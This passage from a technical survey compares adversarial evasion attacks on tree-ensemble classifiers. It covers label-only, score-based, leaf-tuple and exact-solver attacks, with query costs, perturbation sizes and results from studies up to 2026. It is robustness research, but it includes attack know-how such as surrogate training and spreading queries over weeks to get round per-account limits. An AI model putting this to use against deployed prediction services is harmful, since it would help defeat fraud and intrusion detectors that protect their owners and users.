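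Some successful attacks may not cause model errors. The task in the Balance-Scale dataset is to predict which way a scale tips, given the weight on each side and its distance from the centre. With a weight of 2 at distance 3 on the left and a weight of 5 at distance 1 on the right, the scale tips left, because 2 × 3 is more than 5 × 1. If the attacker reduces the left weight to 1, the scale tips right, so a model that changes its prediction is correct.

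XGBoost was also only 80.29% accurate on the credit card data before the attack. With two classes, an input the model already misclassifies has the attacker's desired label from the start. The paper doesn't specify whether the success rate excludes such inputs, which make up about a fifth of the data.

Kazoom withdrew the preprint on 23 November 2025 with the comment "Paper revision". For now, the figures are weak evidence about what an attacker with only labels can do. Ranking features is still a sensible idea, and a surrogate model would be a natural way to get the ranking.

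### Spreading the queries over many inputs

OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump start from nothing for each new input. A surrogate takes most of its queries once, and the attacker can then use it for any number of inputs. If training takes Q queries, the attacker tests one candidate for each of V inputs, and a share r of them succeeds, the number of queries per success is

(Q + V) / (rV).

Papernot and colleagues' reduced-query version takes 3,600 queries to train the surrogate. Assuming a 60% success rate, attacking a single input takes about 6,000 queries per expected success. Attacking 1,000 inputs takes 4,600 queries in total, including one per input, or fewer than eight per success. Five iterations of HopSkipJump take about 840 queries per input, so on these assumptions the surrogate needs fewer queries per success once there are eight or more inputs.

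The attacker can also combine the two methods. If the attacker tests the surrogate's candidates on 1,000 inputs and runs HopSkipJump only on the 400 whose candidates fail, the total would be about 341,000 queries, compared with 840,000 for HopSkipJump alone. The failed candidates may still supply good starting directions, as in the two-tree example.

This calculation doesn't account for perturbation size. The surrogate's candidates may have to go well past each threshold to succeed, and shrinking those perturbations takes additional queries for each input. The 60% is also only an illustration, since Papernot and colleagues didn't run the full attack on a tree.

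The price of queries is unlikely to deter an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues reported that Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction in 2016, so 3,600 queries would have cost 36 cents. A limit on queries per account is a bigger problem, although an attacker can spread the training queries over weeks before choosing any input to attack.

When the owner retrains the target model, its thresholds move and the surrogate may need new labels. Papernot and colleagues tested retraining as a defence by adding their adversarial examples to the training data for Google's model. A new surrogate, trained for three rounds on the retrained model's labels, produced examples that evaded that model 94.2% of the time.

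## Query cost and perturbation size compared with white-box attacks

Someone with a copy of the model file needs neither queries nor a surrogate, and can calculate the distance from an input to the nearest cell with a different label. A model's owner can use this distance to measure how fragile the model is, and a researcher can use it to grade black-box attacks. If the smallest perturbation a query attack finds is ten times this distance, its result greatly understates the model's weakness.

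### How a solver finds the exact minimum

Kantchelian and colleagues compute the shortest distance by mixed-integer programming, a general method for minimizing a quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold gets a variable that is 1 if the input goes left and 0 if it goes right. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. Linear constraints keep these variables consistent, such as by allowing exactly one active leaf per tree and requiring an input below 2 on some feature to also be below 5. Another constraint requires the values of the active leaves to add up to a score that gives the other label.

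For the two-tree ensemble, let pA be 1 when x1 is at most 3, and let pB be 1 when x2 is at most 2. Starting from (0, 0), the problem is

minimize 9(1 − pA) + 4(1 − pB) subject to 1 − 2pA − 2pB > 0.

Here 9(1 − pA) + 4(1 − pB) is the squared L2 distance and 1 − 2pA − 2pB is the model's total. Only pA = pB = 0 makes the total positive, so the minimum squared distance is 13 and the minimum distance is √13. The solver avoids trying every combination by calculating a lower bound on the squared distance for a group of combinations and discarding the group if that bound is above the smallest squared distance found so far.

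The solver can also enforce rules about the data. The user can keep a record in exactly one category by adding a constraint that exactly one of the category columns is 1. Square Attack broke this kind of rule on the fraud data.

The drawback is running time. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a model of 1,000 boosted trees by training it on adversarial examples, and the solver had not finished attacking it after a day on a six-core machine. They then gave the solver an approximate solution to start from, stopped it after an hour and reported the best result so far. Like the result of any other attack, this is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out that checking whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance is potentially much easier than finding the nearest one.

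### Changing one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues gave up the guarantee of an exact answer to gain speed. Their attack works on leaf tuples, which list the leaf that an input reaches in each tree, so every possible tuple corresponds to one cell. The attacker starts in an adversarial cell and looks at all the cells whose tuples differ from the current one in a single tree. The attacker then moves to the adversarial cell among these that is nearest to the original input, and repeats this until no such move gets closer.

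The three-tree example shows how this helps. The original input is (23, 23), and the label-only attacks got stuck at (10, 10). The leaf-tuple attack leaves that corner and reaches the minimum in three moves:

| Move | Tree outputs | Total | Nearest point of the cell | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −5, −1, 3 | −3 | (10, 10) | 26 |
| Tree 2 changes leaf | −5, 1, 3 | −1 | (5, 20) | 21 |
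| Tree 3 changes leaf | −5, 1, 1 | −3 | (5, 23) | 18 |
| Tree 2 changes leaf | −5, 3, 1 | −1 | (20, 23) | 3 |

The attack can still get stuck. Under L-infinity, (10, 10) is 13 away from the original input and (5, 20) is 18 away, so the attacker rejects the move from (10, 10) to (5, 20) and stops with a perturbation more than four times the minimum. The random jumps that Zhang and colleagues added can help the attack escape.

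The leaf-tuple attack avoids most of the work of testing every leaf of every tree for an improvement. With 400 trees of up to 256 leaves each, moving the input into each leaf and evaluating the whole ensemble would take about 100,000 evaluations per step. Changing a tree's leaf can only help if its current leaf has a box edge at the current point, so the attacker considers only those trees. For each one, the attacker takes the region where the other trees' boxes overlap and checks which of this tree's leaves the region can reach, usually only a few because the region is small. The attacker gets the new total by subtracting the old leaf value and adding the new one.

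The attack examined an average of 368 neighbouring cells per iteration on the MNIST model and 24 on HIGGS. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an iteration takes about as much work as evaluating the model once. Compared with trying every leaf, the attack reduced the time per MNIST image from 2.37 to 0.105 seconds, but the average L2 distance rose from 0.081 to 0.108. On HIGGS it was about 100 times as fast, and its distances were 13% larger.

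### The 2020 comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump, the cube attack and the exact solver. The targets were XGBoost models, with ordinary training on nine datasets and robust training on the same nine plus a tenth. All features ranged from 0 to 1, and each task ran on 20 threads. The researchers attacked up to 500 inputs per ordinary model and up to 5,000 per robust one, but ran the exact solver on fewer inputs where it was slow. These are some of the average L-infinity distances:

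| Dataset | Features | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube attack | Leaf tuple | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Web spam | 254 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
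| MNIST, robust training | 784 | 0.513 | 0.389 | 0.296 | 0.290 | 0.270 |

On the ordinary MNIST model, a change of about 4 grey levels out of 255 was enough on average to cause a misclassification, but Sign-OPT needed 50 and HopSkipJump 30. An owner who ran only these two attacks would greatly overestimate how much change the model can withstand. The ratios of about 14 and 8 are approximate because the exact solver's average comes from only 50 images. Under L2, the solver was fast enough to run on all 500 images, and the ratios were larger, at 28 for Sign-OPT and 34 for HopSkipJump.

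The gap was much smaller on diabetes, HIGGS and forest cover type. The number of features seems to matter. On the five ordinary models with at most 54 features, the better of the two label-only attacks found distances at most 2.3 times the exact ones. On the four with at least 254 features, its distances were 4 to 16 times the exact ones. This fits the earlier calculations, in which an estimate from 200 labels becomes less accurate as features are added. But the datasets with more features also differ in other ways (three of the four consist of images), and the study didn't vary the number of features alone.

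Sign-OPT's average L1 distance on the ordinary MNIST model was 22.8, about 110 times the exact minimum of 0.207. A change of just 0.029 in each of the 784 pixels adds up to 22.8, so much of the excess is probably small changes to pixels that didn't need to change. Moving features back to their original values one at a time, as Kazoom and colleagues do in the last stage of their attack, might remove a lot of it, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

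### Robust training changes the ratio

On the robust MNIST model, Sign-OPT's distance was 1.9 times the exact minimum, and HopSkipJump's was 1.4 times. These ratios are much lower mostly because the minimum is larger. No two images can be more than 1 apart under L-infinity, so with a minimum of 0.270, no attack's ratio can exceed 3.7. Sign-OPT's absolute excess over the minimum grew from 0.181 to 0.243.

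Weak attacks also understate what robust training achieves. Each method gives a different answer to how much it increased the average distance on MNIST:

| Method | Ordinary model | Robust model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| Cube attack | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
| Leaf tuple | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| Exact | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |

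The label-only attacks made the ordinary model look much stronger than it was, so there seemed to be less to gain from robust training.

Access to the trees also makes it possible to compute a lower bound on the minimum adversarial perturbation. For the ordinary MNIST model in the same study, a verification method gave an average lower bound of 0.011 in 9.4 seconds per image, and the leaf-tuple attack gave an average upper bound of 0.029 in 0.24 seconds. The solver took 375 seconds per image to find the exact average, 0.014. Under L2, the lower bound was looser, at 0.013 compared with an exact distance of 0.043.

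### What scores add and what the trees add

The cube attack uses the model's scores but not its trees, so its results help separate the benefit of access to scores from the benefit of access to the trees. On the ordinary MNIST model, the perturbation distance roughly halves at each step, from 0.117 with labels alone to 0.056 with scores, 0.029 with the leaf-tuple attack and 0.014 with the exact solver.

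Access to scores helped on most of the other datasets too. Under L-infinity, the cube attack found smaller changes than both label-only attacks on seven of the nine ordinary models and eight of the ten robust ones. The exceptions in both groups were breast cancer and diabetes, the datasets with the fewest features. On ordinary breast cancer trees, its average change was 0.530, compared with 0.256 for HopSkipJump.

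Access to the trees helped attackers less on robust models. On eight of the ten, the cube attack's average perturbation was at most 20% larger than the leaf-tuple attack's, and on MNIST it was only 2% larger. An attacker who sees exact scores from one of these models may gain little from stealing the model file.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked random forests, but did not run the label-only methods on them. On a forest trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the cube and leaf-tuple attacks both found perturbations averaging 0.036 under L-infinity, close to the exact minimum average of 0.032. On the MNIST forest, the cube attack averaged 0.017 and the leaf-tuple attack 0.010, compared with an exact average of 0.009. They trained these forests with XGBoost, whose scores are finer-grained than vote shares.

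Access to the trees doesn't guarantee a small perturbation. The study included an attack by Yang and colleagues that uses the model and its training data but searches only cells that contain a training example. On the ordinary MNIST model, its average distance was 0.983, far larger than for either label-only attack. Few handwritten digits have a training image of a different digit nearby.

These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of access to scores, because the cube attack also makes large jumps instead of small steps and had more starting points than Sign-OPT. Running the same search once with scores and once with only labels would isolate this benefit better. The L2 results are even less suitable for measuring it, since the cube attack minimizes only the L-infinity distance.

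### Seconds and queries

The next table lists query counts and L-infinity results for two ordinary models. The ratio is the average distance divided by the exact distance.

| Attack | Access | Starting points | Model evaluations per iteration | MNIST ratio | MNIST time | HIGGS ratio | HIGGS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 1 | 200 | 13.9 | 3.70 s | 2.3 | 0.465 s |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 1 | 100 to 632 | 8.4 | 1.8 or 28.7 s | 3.0 | 0.157 s |
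| Cube attack | Scores | 20 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.42 s | 1.3 | 0.862 s |
| Leaf tuple | Trees | 20 | equivalent of about 1 | 2.1 | 0.237 s | 1.0 | 0.036 s |
| Exact solver | Trees | none | none | 1 | 375 s | 1 | 52 min |

The paper's introduction gives HopSkipJump's time on MNIST as 1.8 seconds, but the results table gives 28.7, with a note that the running time fluctuated. The lower figure is more plausible for a normal run, since HopSkipJump took 1.68 seconds on the robust MNIST model and 1.81 on Fashion-MNIST. The leaf-tuple attack was about 8 times as fast as HopSkipJump by the lower figure and 121 times as fast by the higher one.

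On HIGGS, the exact solver took 52 minutes per input, while the leaf-tuple attack found adversarial examples at about the same distance in a fraction of a second. The solver probably used most of its time to prove that no closer adversarial example existed.

Zhang and colleagues compared running times because a query is hard to define when the attacker reads the trees. The leaf-tuple attack sends nothing to the target, so the figure of about one evaluation per iteration describes computation on the attacker's own machine. Dyrmishi and colleagues list computation time, memory and number of queries as separate resources, and an attack can use little of one and a lot of another.

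Forty iterations of HopSkipJump use about 17,000 queries, which take seconds on a local copy of the model. The same queries take 14 minutes if a remote service needs 50 milliseconds per answer and accepts one input at a time, and 17 days if the service allows 1,000 queries a day. The exact solver would still take 375 seconds, because an attacker who has the model file doesn't need the service.

Even on a local machine, the black-box attacks spent much of their time evaluating the model. On Fashion-MNIST, XGBoost's code took up 72.8% of Sign-OPT's running time, 57.3% of HopSkipJump's and 73.4% of the cube attack's. Faster model code would narrow the gap with the leaf-tuple attack but probably not close it. If Sign-OPT's share also applies to its L-infinity run, the work outside XGBoost took 1.2 seconds, about three times as long as the whole leaf-tuple attack.

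The study therefore compares the methods fairly for an owner who wants to test a model on a local machine, but it doesn't show how the black-box attacks rank for a given number of queries. It doesn't report total queries, and the 200 queries per iteration for Sign-OPT exclude the line search and binary search.

### Distances on different models

Results from other papers cannot reliably fill this gap, because perturbation distances depend on the model attacked. Cheng and colleagues' OPT attack reached an average L2 distance of 0.55 on a LightGBM model for MNIST, while Sign-OPT reached 1.20 on Zhang and colleagues' ordinary XGBoost model for MNIST. These figures do not show that OPT is twice as good. The exact L2 minimum was 0.043 on the ordinary XGBoost model and 0.670 on the robust one, a 16-fold difference between models of the same data.

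The choice of inputs can matter almost as much. On IJCNN, a dataset with 22 features, the robust model's average exact minimum distance was 0.022 over 1,000 inputs but 0.036 over 500. The ordinary model's average was 0.031, so robust training seems to have weakened the model if the 1,000-input figure is used, but strengthened it if the 500-input figure is used. Dividing an attack's distance by the exact minimum avoids most of these problems, provided both distances come from the same model and inputs.

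### Attacking many inputs with the same model

An owner who tests thousands of inputs has to solve thousands of similar problems. Cascioli and colleagues found that the solutions keep changing the same few features. On MNIST and web spam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their 2024 method uses this regularity to speed up white-box attacks:

1. Attack a batch of 100 inputs and count how often each feature changes.
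2. Select the 5% of features that change most often and allow changes only to these.
3. On the next batch, count how often the restricted search misses an adversarial example that the full search finds. If it misses too many, enlarge the selection to 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40%.
4. Attack the remaining inputs with the selected features.

The restriction makes each problem smaller because the attacker can prune every branch that the fixed features rule out. If an input has an age of 55 and age can't change, a split at age 50 has only one branch left. Any adversarial example for the pruned trees also works on the full ensemble. If the restricted search finds none, one may still exist that changes the fixed features. Cascioli and colleagues therefore offer a mixed mode, which runs the full search whenever the restricted search fails or takes too long.

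They applied the method to the exact solver on an XGBoost model that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9:

| Search | Time for 10,000 inputs | Average L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 20.0 min | 0.008 |
| Restricted | 3.2 min | 0.030 |
| Mixed | 3.6 min | 0.029 |

The restricted search missed only 2.1% of the adversarial examples, so the mixed mode rarely needed the full search. But the distances were almost four times as large, because the nearest adversarial example often involves a feature outside the selection, and the mixed mode stops searching once it has found another within the permitted distance. The method is therefore good for measuring how many inputs are vulnerable within a fixed distance, but poor for measuring the minimal perturbation.

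Across ten datasets, the mixed mode made the exact solver 1.6 to 5.5 times as fast on XGBoost models. Veritas, an approximate white-box attack that looks for the most confident wrong prediction instead of the nearest one, gained the most. On a random forest for road accidents, the restricted search cut Veritas's time from 52 minutes to 1.5 but missed 8.1% of the adversarial examples. The exact solver had more difficulty with forests, where the full search reached the six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets before processing all the inputs.

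Solving time also depends heavily on the model. Twenty minutes for 10,000 inputs is 0.12 seconds each, whereas the same kind of solver took 375 seconds per image in the 2020 study. The newer model had 50 trees of depth 6, while the older one had 200 trees of depth 8 for each of ten classes, and the solver had to handle the 400 trees of two classes at a time.

Cascioli and colleagues tested only white-box attacks, but a black-box attacker could use the same regularity to save queries. The MNIST selection contained 10.6% of the features, or about 83 pixels. By the formula for the accuracy of Sign-OPT's estimate, 21 labels with 83 features give the same angle as 200 labels with 784. The attacker would first have to attack some inputs in full to find out which features matter, and the final distances would probably be larger, as they were for the solver.

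### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of black-box attacks on trees mostly lack an exact baseline. Kazoom and colleagues list white-box attacks only against neural networks, and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* includes only black-box attacks on trees. Zaro's study of network traffic included an exact search, but its models had almost no adversarial examples for any attack to find.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, attacked a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. They ran each attack on 1,000 records, once without restrictions and once with a repair step at the end that rounds numbers and restores valid categories. They also tested A2PM, a method that needs a representative set of clean records and keeps to valid categories from the start. The figures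 are for attacks that accept any wrong label:

| Attack | Predictions changed, no repair | Predictions changed, with repair | Time with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 422 s |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 196 s |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 2.2 s |
| A2PM | not applicable | 89.2% | 0.17 s |

Without the repair, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can only be 0 or 1. Adding the repair eliminated almost half of the attack's successes, because it can move an input back across the boundary after the search has ended. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules at every step instead. A2PM's better result fits the argument for making large changes when attacking trees. A2PM's median distance of about 2 corresponds to switching one category, which a search in small continuous steps can't do directly.

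The study reports times but not query counts. It also doesn't include a white-box attack, so it doesn't show whether a smaller valid change existed in each case. With only four features, an exact search might well be practical.

Random noise is another useful baseline. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared an optimized attack on XGBoost with random changes of the same L-infinity size. On traffic from connected devices, the optimized attack succeeded on 64.7% of inputs at a budget of 0.5, while noise succeeded on 26.1%. The difference was largest, at 52 percentage points, with a budget of 0.1. An attack's advantage over noise can therefore shrink at larger budgets, which cannot be seen from its success rate alone.
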